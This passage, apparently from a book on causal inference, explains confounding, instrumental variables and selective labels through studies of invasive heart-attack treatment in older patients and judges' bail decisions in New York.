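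Complier estimates sometimes match estimates for everyone. *Nonparametric identification and efficient estimation of causal effects with instrumental variables* (2024) reanalysed an experiment that randomly assigned English adults to make weekly investments and then measured their political views. The estimated effect was about the same for compliers as for the whole population, although the latter estimate needed further assumptions. For divorce or quitting a job, there is good reason to expect a large difference, since most people who stay are better off staying and stay for that reason.

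The same reasoning limits Levitt's rule even among the undecided. If people began to make a change whenever they were in doubt, those still in doubt would have less to gain from it. The 2.15 points describe people who were undecided before such a shift, and the gain for the undecided would shrink as the shift progressed.

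## Invasive treatment after a heart attack

Doctors treating a heart attack also choose between a riskier option and a safer one, but unlike Levitt's participants they seldom leave the choice to chance. A heart attack, or *acute myocardial infarction*, happens when a blocked coronary artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. Doctors can treat it with drugs alone, such as aspirin and other medicines that prevent clots. They can also add *cardiac catheterisation*, in which a doctor threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart and injects dye so that narrowed arteries show up on an X-ray. If a narrowing is worth treating, the next step is *revascularisation*, in which a cardiologist widens the artery with a balloon and usually a stent (a small mesh tube), or a surgeon bypasses the narrowing.

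Catheterisation, along with any procedure that follows it, is the risky option. It can cause bleeding and other complications within days, but it may lower the chance of another heart attack or death in later years. Drugs alone are the safe option, which doctors call conservative treatment.

### Who gets the procedure

Doctors tend to offer catheterisation to patients they expect to withstand it. Stukel, Fisher and colleagues (2007), in *Analysis of Observational Studies in the Presence of Treatment Selection Bias*, studied 122,124 heart attack patients aged 65 to 84 on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. All were medically eligible for catheterisation in 1994 or 1995, and 60 per cent had it within 30 days. Based on the patients' condition on arrival, the predicted one-year death rate was about 21 per cent for those who had the procedure and 32 per cent for those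 who did not.

The researchers also estimated each patient's propensity score. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest scores, 18 per cent had catheterisation, and predicted one-year mortality was about 54 per cent. Among the tenth with the highest scores, 90 per cent had it, and predicted mortality was about 13 per cent.

Medical researchers call this problem *confounding by indication*. An indication is a doctor's reason for giving a treatment, and that reason often also affects how the patient would do without it. This can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. *Effect of hospital assignment on mortality for AMI patients*, a Norwegian study, found that patients sent straight to a hospital that could widen arteries had higher short-term mortality than similar patients sent elsewhere, perhaps because the worst cases went there. When the researchers used local habits in earlier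 years as an instrument, the estimate showed lower mortality instead, but it was not statistically significant.

Treating the fittest patients may not be the best use of the procedure. If catheterisation cut every patient's risk of dying within a year by a sixth, it would save about 9 in every 100 patients least likely to get it, but only about 2 in every 100 most likely to get it. Some researchers call the tendency to treat lower-risk patients more often the treatment-risk paradox. But frail patients may have more complications, or die of something else first, so their relative benefit may be smaller.

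### Several methods, one set of patients

Stukel and colleagues compared the death rates of treated and untreated patients over seven years. They adjusted for 65 recorded variables, including age, other illnesses, condition on arrival and type of hospital. They adjusted using ordinary regression, grouping patients by propensity score, and matching them on that score and age. They then used the catheterisation rate in the patient's region as an instrumental variable.

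| Method | Mortality of treated patients relative to untreated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| Regression on 65 variables | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Propensity score groups | 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| Propensity score matching | 0.54 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Regional rate as instrument | 0.84 | 0.79 to 0.90 |

Regression and propensity scores agree because both adjust only for the same 65 variables. Stukel and colleagues also tried a propensity score built from 750 variables, but these were just the original 65 and combinations of them, and the estimate did not change.

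An invented example shows how far a missing variable could distort both regression and matching. Suppose that among patients who look identical in the records, half are robust and half are frail. With or without catheterisation, a robust patient has a 20 per cent chance of dying within four years and a frail one a 60 per cent chance. Doctors can see who is frail, so they catheterise 80 per cent of the robust patients and 20 per cent of the frail ones. Then 28 per cent of the treated patients die within four years, compared with 52 per cent of the untreated ones. Both methods would estimate a mortality ratio of 0.54, even though the treatment has no effect on survival.

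Stukel and colleagues list real factors that could play this part. The data seldom capture changes in heart tracings during the hospital stay. They may show that a patient has another illness but not how severe it is, and they usually leave out the patient's mobility and preferences.

Some of the contrast between 0.54 and 0.84 comes from the scale of measurement. The instrumental estimate is a difference in mortality at a fixed date, which the researchers converted into a ratio, whereas the other estimates compare death rates over the whole seven years. At four years, treated patients' mortality was 33.9 percentage points lower before adjustment, 20.7 points lower after regression and 9.7 points lower with the instrument. As ratios, these are 0.45, 0.67 and 0.84. On the same scale, then, the estimated benefit was about twice as large with regression as with the instrument, rather than three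 times as large, as 0.54 and 0.84 would suggest.

### Distance and region as instruments

Geography can serve as an instrument because people rarely choose where to live with a future heart attack in mind. In the invented example, if every region has the same mix of robust and frail patients, 40 per cent die in each region no matter how many patients doctors catheterise, so the instrument correctly shows no benefit.

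McClellan, McNeil and Newhouse (1994), in *Does more intensive treatment of acute myocardial infarction in the elderly reduce mortality?*, used Medicare records from 1987 to 1991. Their instrument was how much farther a patient lived from a hospital that performed catheterisation than from one that did not. Patients who lived relatively close to a catheterisation hospital were more likely to have the procedure, but were about as ill as the others on the recorded measures.

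McClellan and colleagues found that extra use of invasive procedures lowered mortality over the next one to four years by at most 5 percentage points. The gain appeared within the first day, too early for the procedures to explain most of it. Hospitals equipped for catheterisation probably also gave better emergency care. Distance therefore affected survival by a route other than the procedure, which violates one of the conditions for an instrument. McClellan and colleagues concluded that the procedures themselves added little to the survival of these patients.

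Stukel and colleagues used the catheterisation rates of 566 regions, which ranged from 29 to 82 per cent. Their published figures allow a rough version of the calculation. In the fifth of patients in the regions with the lowest rates, doctors catheterised 42.8 per cent, and 25.0 per cent died within a year. In the fifth with the highest rates, doctors catheterised 65.0 per cent, and 22.3 per cent died. Dividing the 2.7-point difference in mortality by the 22.2-point difference in treatment gives a reduction in the risk of death within a year of about 12 percentage points per extra patient treated.

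But patients in the high-rate regions were slightly healthier on arrival. Their predicted mortality was 24.6 per cent, compared with 26.1 in the low-rate regions, and this difference accounts for 1.5 of the 2.7 points. The remaining 1.2 points imply a benefit of 5.4 points, the same as the paper's one-year estimate.

Stukel and colleagues describe the regions' average severity as remarkably similar, and the differences are small compared with the 11-point gap between treated and untreated patients. But the division magnifies small differences. If health differences not recorded in patients' charts also lowered mortality in the high-rate regions by 0.6 points, half of the estimated one-year benefit would disappear.

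Regions with high catheterisation rates also had more specialised staff and coronary care units, which would make the procedure look better than it is. But they gave patients less of the drug treatment that trials had shown to work, which would make the procedure look worse. The data can't separate these effects from the effect of catheterisation.

The instrument's estimate applies only to marginal patients, those who would have catheterisation in a high-rate region but not in a low-rate one. Stukel and colleagues therefore recommend it for questions such as whether a region should build more catheterisation laboratories, not for decisions about a particular patient.

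The average benefit could really be larger than the benefit at the margin if doctors first treat the patients with the most to gain. Stukel and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap between their estimates, because regions that did few procedures were no better than other regions at choosing the high-risk patients likely to benefit.

Their main argument for the instrument is that randomised trials had found reductions in mortality of 8 to 21 per cent, a range that includes their own estimate of 16 per cent. This is weaker support than it looks, because neither of the two pooled analyses behind that range compared catheterisation with no catheterisation. One compared emergency artery-widening with clot-dissolving drugs, and the other compared routine invasive treatment with a selective approach in which some patients also had invasive treatment.

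McClellan and colleagues found a smaller effect. Stukel and colleagues attribute the difference to a weaker instrument, since catheterisation rates in the earlier study varied only from 15 to 27 per cent. The marginal patients probably differed too, because doctors treated about a fifth of all patients in the earlier study and more than half in the later one. Treatment had also changed between the studies.

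### Copying a trial from hospital records

More recent research has focused on *NSTEMI* (non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction) in people in their late seventies and older, whom earlier trials mostly left out. An NSTEMI is a heart attack that lacks a particular pattern on the heart tracing and usually involves a partly blocked artery. Doctors have more time to decide how to treat these patients than they do when an artery is completely blocked.

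Kaura, Sterne and colleagues (2020), in *Invasive versus non-invasive management of older patients with non-ST elevation myocardial infarction*, studied the records of 1,976 patients aged 80 and over from five British hospital groups. They used *target trial emulation*, which means writing down the rules of the trial one would like to run and then applying them to existing records. They began follow-up when troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, reached its peak, and counted patients as treated if they had catheterisation within the next three days.

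A trial enrols only patients who could receive either treatment, so Kaura and colleagues dropped patients at the extremes of the propensity score. None of the 188 patients with the lowest scores had early catheterisation, and 69 per cent died during the study. Of the 187 with the highest scores, all but six had it, and 25 per cent of those treated died. No statistical method could have revealed much about how the first group would have done with the procedure.

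Among the rest, estimated five-year mortality was 36 per cent with invasive treatment and 55 per cent without. The *hazard ratio*, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 0.68 (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.84). Kaura and colleagues concluded that the survival advantage seen in younger patients appeared to extend to those over 80.

They took particular care over *immortal time bias*. Patients who die while waiting for the procedure are counted as untreated, which makes the procedure look more effective than it is. This bias also affects Stukel's regression and matching estimates, because patients in that study could have the procedure up to 30 days after admission.

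In Kaura's data, 78 patients with suitable propensity scores died within the first three days, and 21 of them had already had the procedure. Kaura and colleagues divided the other 57 at random according to their propensity scores, which put about 10 in the invasive group and 47 in the conservative group. The hazard ratio would have been 0.50 if they had counted all 78 as conservative and 1.05 if they had counted all 78 as invasive. Both extremes are unrealistic, but the way 5 per cent of the patients are classified could change the result from a halving of the death rate to no benefit.

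The researchers also calculated that a hidden factor could explain their result if it was associated with a 1.94-fold difference in both the chance of treatment and the chance of death. Frailty could plausibly have associations that strong. Only about 5 per cent of their patients had a record of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. When researchers tested the cognition of patients of similar age for the randomised trial described next, about 62 per cent scored below the normal range, though many of these cases must have been mild. Hospital records evidently omit much of what a doctor might notice at the bedside.

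### What the randomised trials found

Kunadian, Mossop and colleagues (2024), in *Invasive treatment strategy for older patients with myocardial infarction*, reported SENIOR-RITA, the trial that Kaura and colleagues had been waiting for. At 48 British sites, Kunadian's team randomly assigned 1,518 NSTEMI patients aged 75 and over to drugs alone or to drugs plus catheterisation, with revascularisation where appropriate. The median age was 82, and about a third of the patients were frail.

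Over a median of 4.1 years, 25.6 per cent of the invasive group and 26.3 per cent of the conservative group died from cardiovascular disease or had a non-fatal heart attack, which was the main endpoint (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.77 to 1.14). Fewer of the invasive group had non-fatal heart attacks, 11.7 per cent against 15.0. More of them died of any cause, 36.1 per cent against 32.3, but chance could explain that difference.

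In the trial, the procedure had little immediate risk and an early benefit that was gone by five years, whereas doctors usually think of it as an immediate risk taken for a long-term gain. Fewer than 1 per cent of patients had complications from the procedure. After a year, 12.8 per cent of the invasive group and 16.8 per cent of the conservative group had reached the main endpoint, but by five years 35.4 and 34.8 per cent had. More than half of all the deaths had causes other than cardiovascular disease, so opening an artery could not have prevented them.

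Pooled trials show similar results. *Invasive vs. conservative management of older patients with non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome* combines the individual records of 1,479 patients over 70 from six trials. Within a year, 24.5 per cent of the invasive group and 28.9 per cent of the conservative group had died or had a heart attack (hazard ratio 0.87, confidence interval 0.63 to 1.22). Idowu, Adebolu and colleagues (2025), in *Routine Invasive vs Conservative Management of NSTEMI in Elderly Patients*, pooled eight trials, including SENIOR-RITA, with 3,275 patients aged 70 and over. Invasive treatment made no clear difference to deaths (36.5 per cent, against 35.3 per cent with conservative treatment), but it reduced further heart attacks from 19.4 to 14.8 per cent and increased major bleeding from 4.9 to 6.8 per cent. Their search ended in December 2024, so they could not include EVAOLD,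 a trial in older patients covered in the American College of Cardiology's *CorCal Outcomes, EVAOLD, ISOLEDS Inform CV Risk Prediction, Post-MI Treatment and Stenting Strategies* (2026).

Studies without random assignment continue to find large benefits. *Conservative versus Invasive Strategy in Elderly Patients with Non-ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, a European registry study, matched 319 pairs of patients aged 75 and over by propensity score. Within one year, 12 per cent of the invasive group and 18 per cent of the conservative group died of cardiovascular disease, had a stroke or had another acute heart problem.

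| | Design | Patients | Outcome | Invasive relative to conservative (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European registry | Propensity score matching | 638 | Cardiovascular death, acute heart problem or stroke | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.81) |
| Kaura and colleagues | Trial copied from records | 1,578 | Death | 0.68 (0.55 to 0.84) |
| Kunadian and colleagues | Randomised trial | 1,518 | Death | 1.13 (0.95 to 1.34) |
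| Idowu and colleagues | Eight randomised trials | 3,275 | Death | 1.07 (0.90 to 1.26) |

The last row is an odds ratio and the others are hazard ratios, but the difference between the two measures is too small to affect the comparison. Idowu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to selection bias in the observational studies. They cite an earlier review in which 22 observational studies together showed lower mortality after invasive treatment, while five randomised trials did not.

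### Crossovers and patients who stayed out of the trial

Randomised trials have weaknesses too. In SENIOR-RITA, 10 per cent of the invasive group did not have catheterisation, and 24 per cent of the conservative group had it later because of continuing symptoms. Assignment to the invasive group therefore raised the share of patients who had the procedure by only about 66 percentage points. The researchers compared the groups as assigned, which measures the effect of a policy of routine catheterisation but understates the effect of the procedure itself.

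We can roughly correct for crossovers by using assignment as an instrument and dividing its effect by 0.66. At the most favourable end of the confidence interval for deaths, assignment to the invasive group would have cut mortality by 5 per cent, or about 1.6 percentage points. The correction raises that to about 2.5 points. Kaura's estimate was 19 points at five years, so crossovers explain very little of the disagreement.

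The patients who joined the trial may also have been unusual. Only about one in five of the 6,977 patients screened took part. A doctor who was sure a patient needed the procedure had good reason not to leave the choice to chance, so the trial may have drawn mostly on close calls, as Levitt's website did. Of the patients screened but not randomised, 55 per cent had invasive treatment and 44 per cent had conservative treatment. They were about the same age as the participants and included about the same share of women, but as with Stukel's matched pairs, the groups may still have differed in ways that were not recorded.

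If close calls gain less than other patients, Kaura's estimate should have moved towards the trial's when the researchers looked only at patients in the middle half of the propensity scores. But with early deaths excluded, the hazard ratio was 0.56 both for that group and for the full sample. Closeness on recorded factors therefore doesn't explain the disagreement, though doctors may have judged closeness by factors missing from the records.

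SENIOR-RITA was also smaller than planned, with 394 patients reaching the main endpoint instead of 688. Its confidence interval includes reductions of up to 23 per cent in that endpoint, so invasive treatment could still moderately reduce heart attacks. The results are much harder to reconcile with a one-third reduction in deaths.

Stukel's estimate of a sixth could still be right, because Stukel's patients were younger, most had the other type of heart attack, and they were treated in the 1990s.

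### When copies agree with trials

Observational data don't always mislead, despite the failure to match SENIOR-RITA. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that used American insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. For each trial, the team registered its plan before looking at outcomes, applied the trial's entry rules to the claims, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics.

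Across the trials, the correlation between the copied results and the real ones was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It was 0.93 in the 16 cases where the team could copy the design closely, and 0.53 in the other 16, with an interval from 0 to 0.83. Wang and Schneeweiss made this division after seeing the results, so it is less convincing than the planned analyses. Leaving out one or two unusual trials could also change the overall correlation to anything from 0.44 to 0.86. In a stricter test, the team copied two trials before their results were public, and both copies agreed with the trials on all three of the team's measures.

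Much of the disagreement came from differences in what the studies measured. Several lung-disease trials made patients stop their usual medicine on entry, but ordinary patients don't do this when they start a new drug. Three trials of clot-preventing drugs began treatment in hospital. Insurance claims do not show hospital medicines, so the copies had to start after discharge. They therefore included only patients who had survived their hospital stay, a selection much like the one that affects catheterisation.

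Adjustment often worked well in this project. In the LEADER diabetes trial, the new drug reduced the main outcome by 13 per cent. In the claims, the estimated reduction was 43 per cent before matching and 18 per cent afterwards. But for catheterisation, adjusting for 65 variables moved Stukel's estimate only from 0.36 to 0.51.

Stukel and colleagues had suggested a reason for this difference. Hidden factors are more likely to balance out when doctors choose between two treatments with similar uses and risks, such as two drugs for the same condition. A choice between surgery and no surgery depends much more on how strong the patient seems. Most of the drug trials in RCT-DUPLICATE compared one active drug with another, and the project's team picked trials it thought it could copy, so the results are close to a best case.

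Wang and Schneeweiss also measured each disagreement in standard errors. By the same formula, Kaura's hazard ratio for death is more than 3.5 standard errors from SENIOR-RITA's, a wider gap than in all but one of the 30 drug comparisons with a pooled result. The studies' patients differed somewhat. Kaura's were all at least 80 years old, and 74 per cent of those treated had revascularisation, compared with 50 per cent in the trial. Some of the gap may therefore be a real difference in benefit. But Kaura and colleagues had written down their target trial, excluded patients who were not comparable and dealt carefully with early deaths, so the most likely cause of most of the gap is doctors' judgement of which patients were strong enough for treatment.

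## Releasing defendants on bail

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant, refuse release, or set *bail*, a sum that the defendant pays to go free and loses by failing to return. Release is risky because the defendant may miss a court date or commit another offence. Detention is safe for the court but expensive. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) puts the average stay in New York City's jails at about two months and the cost of jailing someone for a year at about $30,000.

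In one study of New York, judges released 73.6 per cent of defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released later missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date. Researchers usually count defendants who cannot pay their bail as detained.

### Selective labels

The 15.2 per cent describes only the defendants whom judges released. If judges can partly predict who will return to court, the defendants they detained would have missed court more often. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a program learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes their description of the problem: "observed outcomes are themselves a consequence of the existing choices" of the people making the decisions.

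Bail is simpler to analyze than football or heart treatment in one respect, because the result of the safe option is known for every defendant. A defendant in jail cannot skip court, whereas an analyst has to estimate what a punt or a course of drugs would have achieved. We can therefore work out exactly what would happen if judges detained more of the people they released, but not if they released more of the people they detained.

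About 11 per cent of all defendants were released and then missed court. Without further information, the share who would have missed court if judges had released everyone could be anywhere from 11 per cent (if all the detained defendants had come back) to 38 per cent (if none had).

### Two judges with similar cases

Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges hear similar defendants. The strict judge releases 70 per cent of them, and the lenient judge releases 80 per cent.

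| | Released, per 100 defendants | Share of the released who missed court | Missed court, per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 70 | 15% | 10.5 |
| Lenient judge | 80 | 17% | 13.6 |
| Difference | 10 | 31% | 3.1 |

The lenient judge released ten more people per hundred and had 3.1 more missed court dates, so the extra ten missed court 31 per cent of the time. In general,

failure rate of the extra cases = (r₂ × f₂ − r₁ × f₁) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)

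where r is a judge's release rate, f is the failure rate among the people that judge released, and the lenient judge is number 2. The judges' own failure rates differ by only two percentage points, but the extra defendants were twice as likely to fail as the strict judge's.

These ten are the marginal cases. If a court regards one missed date as twice as bad as one needless detention, its break-even failure rate is one in three, so releasing people with a 31 per cent risk is only narrowly justified. The 17 per cent rate makes the decision look much easier than it is.

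The formula is the ratio Levitt used for his coin tosses, with the judge as the instrument. The compliers are the defendants whom the lenient judge would release and the strict judge would not. The same ratio failed for the fourth downs of 2014 and 2024 because teams had changed in between. Comparing two judges in the same courthouse in the same month largely avoids this problem.

As in Levitt's experiment, dividing by a small difference magnifies errors. If the lenient judge's failure rate were 16 per cent instead of 17, the marginal rate would fall from 31 to 23 per cent. With 1,000 cases per judge, chance alone makes the marginal rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points. With 10,000 cases per judge, the uncertainty is about 5 points.

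### Testing a prediction on the lenient judges' cases

Kleinberg and colleagues used these differences between judges to test whether a computer could rank defendants by risk better than judges do. They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They trained a program on some of those released to predict who would miss court based on age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They then tested it on cases not used in training.

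Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed court. Like coaches who kick, the judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known about it and still thought detention was worse.

If judges rank defendants correctly and differ only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge should detain the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge would release. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by sorting judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. By the program's ranking, the second group could have made all its extra detentions from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third came from there.

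To test whether the judges or the program ranked defendants better, the researchers started with the people whom the most lenient group of judges had released, since the records show how all of them behaved. They removed the people the program ranked riskiest, one after another, until the release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges, and then counted the missed court dates among those who remained. This method, which they call *contraction*, doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved.

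The second group's extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. With the same number of detentions, the program would have reduced them by 20.1 per cent. It would have achieved the same 9.9 per cent reduction by raising the detention rate by 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6. On average across the four stricter groups, the program needed about half as many extra detentions as the judges for the same reduction.

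This test could make the program look better than it is if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting bad risks that the records don't reveal, because the program starts with the people they released. In that case, people released by the stricter judges should have missed court more often than people with similar records released by the lenient ones. Kleinberg and colleagues found almost no difference. But an opposite effect could have hidden one, because a stricter judge with useful private information would release only the safest people among those with similar records.

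### Letting the program choose everyone

The study's best-known results come from a simulation in which the program decides every case. At the judges' release rate, it would have cut missed court dates by about 25 per cent, or it could have cut the number of people in jail by about 42 per cent with no increase in missed court dates. In a second dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties, the corresponding reductions were 19 and 25 per cent.

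These figures depend on guesses, because the program would release some people whom the judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that those people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They note that this could go wrong if judges never released young men with gang tattoos, and the tattoos were a strong sign of risk but didn't appear in the data. The simulation would then assign tattooed young men the same risk as other young men.

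To see how much this could matter, the researchers supposed that everyone whom the most lenient judges had detained would have missed court. The program still achieved 58 per cent of the original reduction in missed court dates and 44 per cent of the original reduction in jailing, which left reductions of about 14 and 19 per cent. The gains remain because most of them come from detaining risky people whom the judges had released, and whose behaviour was recorded. The simulation also assumes that judges would always follow the program.

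Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a second program to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. This suggests that when judges departed from their usual pattern, they were more often reacting to irrelevant factors, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, than to useful private information. But this comparison also requires guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released.

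### A judge who releases everyone

The failure rate of all defendants, including those in jail, would be easy to find if one judge with a random set of cases released everybody. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) call this hypothetical judge "supremely lenient" and estimate the judge's failure rate by extending the trend among real judges.

In the two-judge example, the failure rate among released defendants rises from 15 to 17 per cent as the release rate rises from 70 to 80 per cent. If this trend were linear, the failure rate would reach 21 per cent when all defendants were released. Failures per hundred defendants would then rise from 13.6 to 21 as the last 20 were released, so those 20 would have a failure rate of 7.4 ÷ 20, or 37 per cent.

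Arnold and colleagues measured racial discrimination in bail decisions using data on 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges. Within the same court and period, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. To tell how much of this gap reflected differences in risk, the researchers needed the average misconduct risk for all white defendants and for all Black defendants. They counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

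| Misconduct rate | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Among those released | 27% | 33% |
| Everyone, straight-line trend | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Everyone, quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Everyone, flexible local trend | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Everyone, lowest and highest possible | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% |

The choice of curve matters more than these rates suggest, because the estimates differ only for the minority of defendants who were jailed, and the behaviour of the rest is known. The three estimates imply that roughly 49 to 61 per cent of the detained white defendants and 53 to 67 per cent of the detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

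Arnold and colleagues' conclusion about discrimination is less sensitive to the choice of trend. With the flexible trend, which gave the smallest estimate, white defendants were 4.2 percentage points more likely to be free than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which is 62 per cent of the original gap in release rates. The 4.2-point difference would disappear if the misconduct rate were 51.6 per cent for Black defendants, close to the highest possible value, and remained 34.6 per cent for white defendants.

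The researchers tested their method on a quantity they knew for every defendant, the misconduct predicted from the defendant's record. Extending the trend from the lenient judges gave averages very close to the true ones. This supports the choice of curve, but it can't show whether the same curve fits the information that judges see and the records omit. For example, if the most lenient judges were also the best at judging character, the real trend could bend beyond the most lenient judge observed.

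### Whether the judges' cases are really alike

All these methods work only if judges receive similar defendants. New York assigns judges to court shifts on a rotating schedule, and most defendants appear soon after their arrest, so lawyers and police have little chance to pick a judge. But judges can ask for particular days, so researchers compare only judges who worked in the same courtroom, on the same shift and weekday, in the same month.

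Arnold and colleagues found that defendants' recorded characteristics barely predicted how lenient their judge would be. The remaining differences were consistent with chance, though less clearly for Black defendants (p = 0.10) than for white defendants (p = 0.30). The economist Ashesh Rambachan ran similar checks on New York data, and they failed only for young Black defendants.

Measuring leniency can also reintroduce selection bias. A judge who happens to draw several trustworthy defendants will release more people and see fewer failures, and so will look both lenient and successful. Researchers therefore leave out each defendant's own case when they calculate the judge's release rate. *Leniency Designs* (2025) recommends an estimator that avoids this bias even when many judges each hear a limited number of cases.

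The judge must also affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining the defendant. This is more plausible because bail judges make one decision, but that decision can include a bail amount, and a defendant with more money at stake may be more likely to return to court. Arnold and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable and cite two studies that found no separate effect of the amount.

### Judges who disagree about who is risky

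The two-judge calculation also needs an assumption that economists call *monotonicity*. The lenient judge must release everyone whom the strict judge would release, plus others. Judges must therefore rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how many they release.

Suppose instead that, per hundred defendants, the lenient judge releases 15 whom the strict judge would detain but detains 5 whom the strict judge would release. The gaps between the judges are still 10 releases and 3.1 missed court dates, so the formula still gives 31 per cent. But if the 5 would miss court 10 per cent of the time, the rate for the 15 is 24 per cent. If the 5 would miss court half the time, the rate for the 15 is 37 per cent. The 5 correspond to the defiers in Levitt's experiment.

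Researchers can test monotonicity because it implies that two judges who release the same share of defendants release the same people, so they should have the same number of failures per hundred cases. Each extra release can also add at most one failure. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, devised a test of monotonicity and of the assumption that judges affect outcomes only through the release decision, and applied it to pretrial detention in New York. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, later proposed a test that uses all the relevant information in the data. A failed test doesn't by itself show which assumption is wrong.

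Monotonicity often fails. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, note that statistical tests frequently reject it. They also cite more direct evidence from panels of judges ruling on the same case, who often disagree in ways that monotonicity rules out. Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter groups of judges released no more people than lenient groups at any level of predicted risk, but judges can still disagree about individuals within each level.

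Frandsen and colleagues suggest a weaker condition, *average monotonicity*. It allows some lenient judges to detain a defendant whom some strict judges would release, provided that, across judges, leniency is positively correlated with releasing that defendant. They similarly weaken the other assumption, allowing judges to affect defendants in ways other than through release as long as those effects are unrelated to leniency. Under these conditions the ratio is still a proper weighted average of the effects of release on different defendants.

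A weighted average may not be the estimate a court needs. Suppose the strict judge in the example has to raise the release rate to 80 per cent. This judge may not pick the same extra ten people as the lenient one, so the 31 per cent rate may not apply. If the court instead sends the strict judge's cases to the lenient judge, missed court dates rise by exactly 3.1 per hundred, whether or not the judges agree about whom to release.

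Kolesár and colleagues studied what can be learned about such policies from the New York data without assuming monotonicity. If judges released everyone, the newly released defendants would have a higher misconduct rate than the people judges release now. Assuming monotonicity would not make this estimate more precise, because the outcome of detention is already known. The researchers also considered requiring the strictest 90 per cent of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient tenth. The data alone cannot narrow the range of possible misconduct rates among the extra defendants released under that policy, since the strict judges might choose people whom no judge has ever released. Kolesár and colleagues could narrow the range only by assuming a limit on how often judges disagree, using the rulings of judicial panels in São Paulo as a guide.

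### When private information can excuse a judge

Judges see how defendants behave in court and who has come to support them, but few records contain this information. One solution is to study courts where judges have only the file. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in Utah in which judges made the first decision about release from paperwork alone, usually without meeting the defendant. The trial added a computed risk score to the files of randomly chosen defendants. The researchers could see everything the judge saw, including the charges and the police statement, so it is plausible that no factor hidden from them influenced the decisions.

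*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when judges know more than the records contain, analysts can generally obtain only a range for an algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, they have to assume that judges use no relevant information outside the records and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

A range can still be enough to show that a judge is making mistakes. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2022; journal version 2024) shows when this is possible.

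Suppose a judge releases 70 per cent of defendants with good records, and 6 per cent of those released miss court, or 4.2 per hundred defendants. Lenient judges release 95 per cent of similar defendants, and 8 per cent of those released miss court, or 7.6 per hundred. Even if the five they detain would all have missed court, the total would be only 12.6 per hundred. So if the first judge had released the other 30 defendants, at most 12.6 − 4.2 = 8.4 of them would have missed court, or 28 per cent. Suppose the same judge also releases half the defendants with bad records, and 40 per cent of those released miss court.

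No private information can justify this pattern if the judge applies one standard. If a judge releases every defendant below a certain level of risk and detains the rest, any group of released defendants will have an average risk below that level, and any group of detained defendants will have an average risk above it. Here the level would have to be both at least 40 per cent and at most 28 per cent, which is impossible. The judge could have done better by releasing more people with good records and fewer with bad ones.

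The argument requires a useful upper limit on the risk of the detained defendants, which the lenient judges supply in this example. Without that limit, all the detained defendants might have missed court, and the judge could have had perfect private information. The analyst also has to assume that some recorded characteristics affect the judge's prediction but not how much risk the judge will accept. If a judge may apply a different standard to every kind of defendant, any pattern of releases can be deliberate.

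Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. He let each judge's standard vary with the defendant's race, then with race and age, then with race and the seriousness of the charge. After allowing for the number of tests, he found that 20 to 32 per cent of the judges made predictable mistakes about who would miss court, whatever private information they had. These are minimum figures, because the limits on the detained defendants' risk are often too loose to reveal a mistake.

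Kleinberg and colleagues compared the program with all judges together. Rambachan points out that this comparison assumes judges have the same standards and equally good private information. His test doesn't rely on either assumption, so it provides stronger evidence that some judges make mistakes, but it identifies far fewer mistakes.

The judges made most of their mistakes on defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk, whom they treated as more alike than they were. Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges with an algorithm, assuming the worst that the data allowed about the detained defendants. When the algorithm decided only the highest- and lowest-risk cases, the results were never worse than the judges' and were up to 20 per cent better. When it decided every case, the results depended on how much weight he gave to missed court dates and to detention, and with some weights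 they were up to 25 per cent worse.
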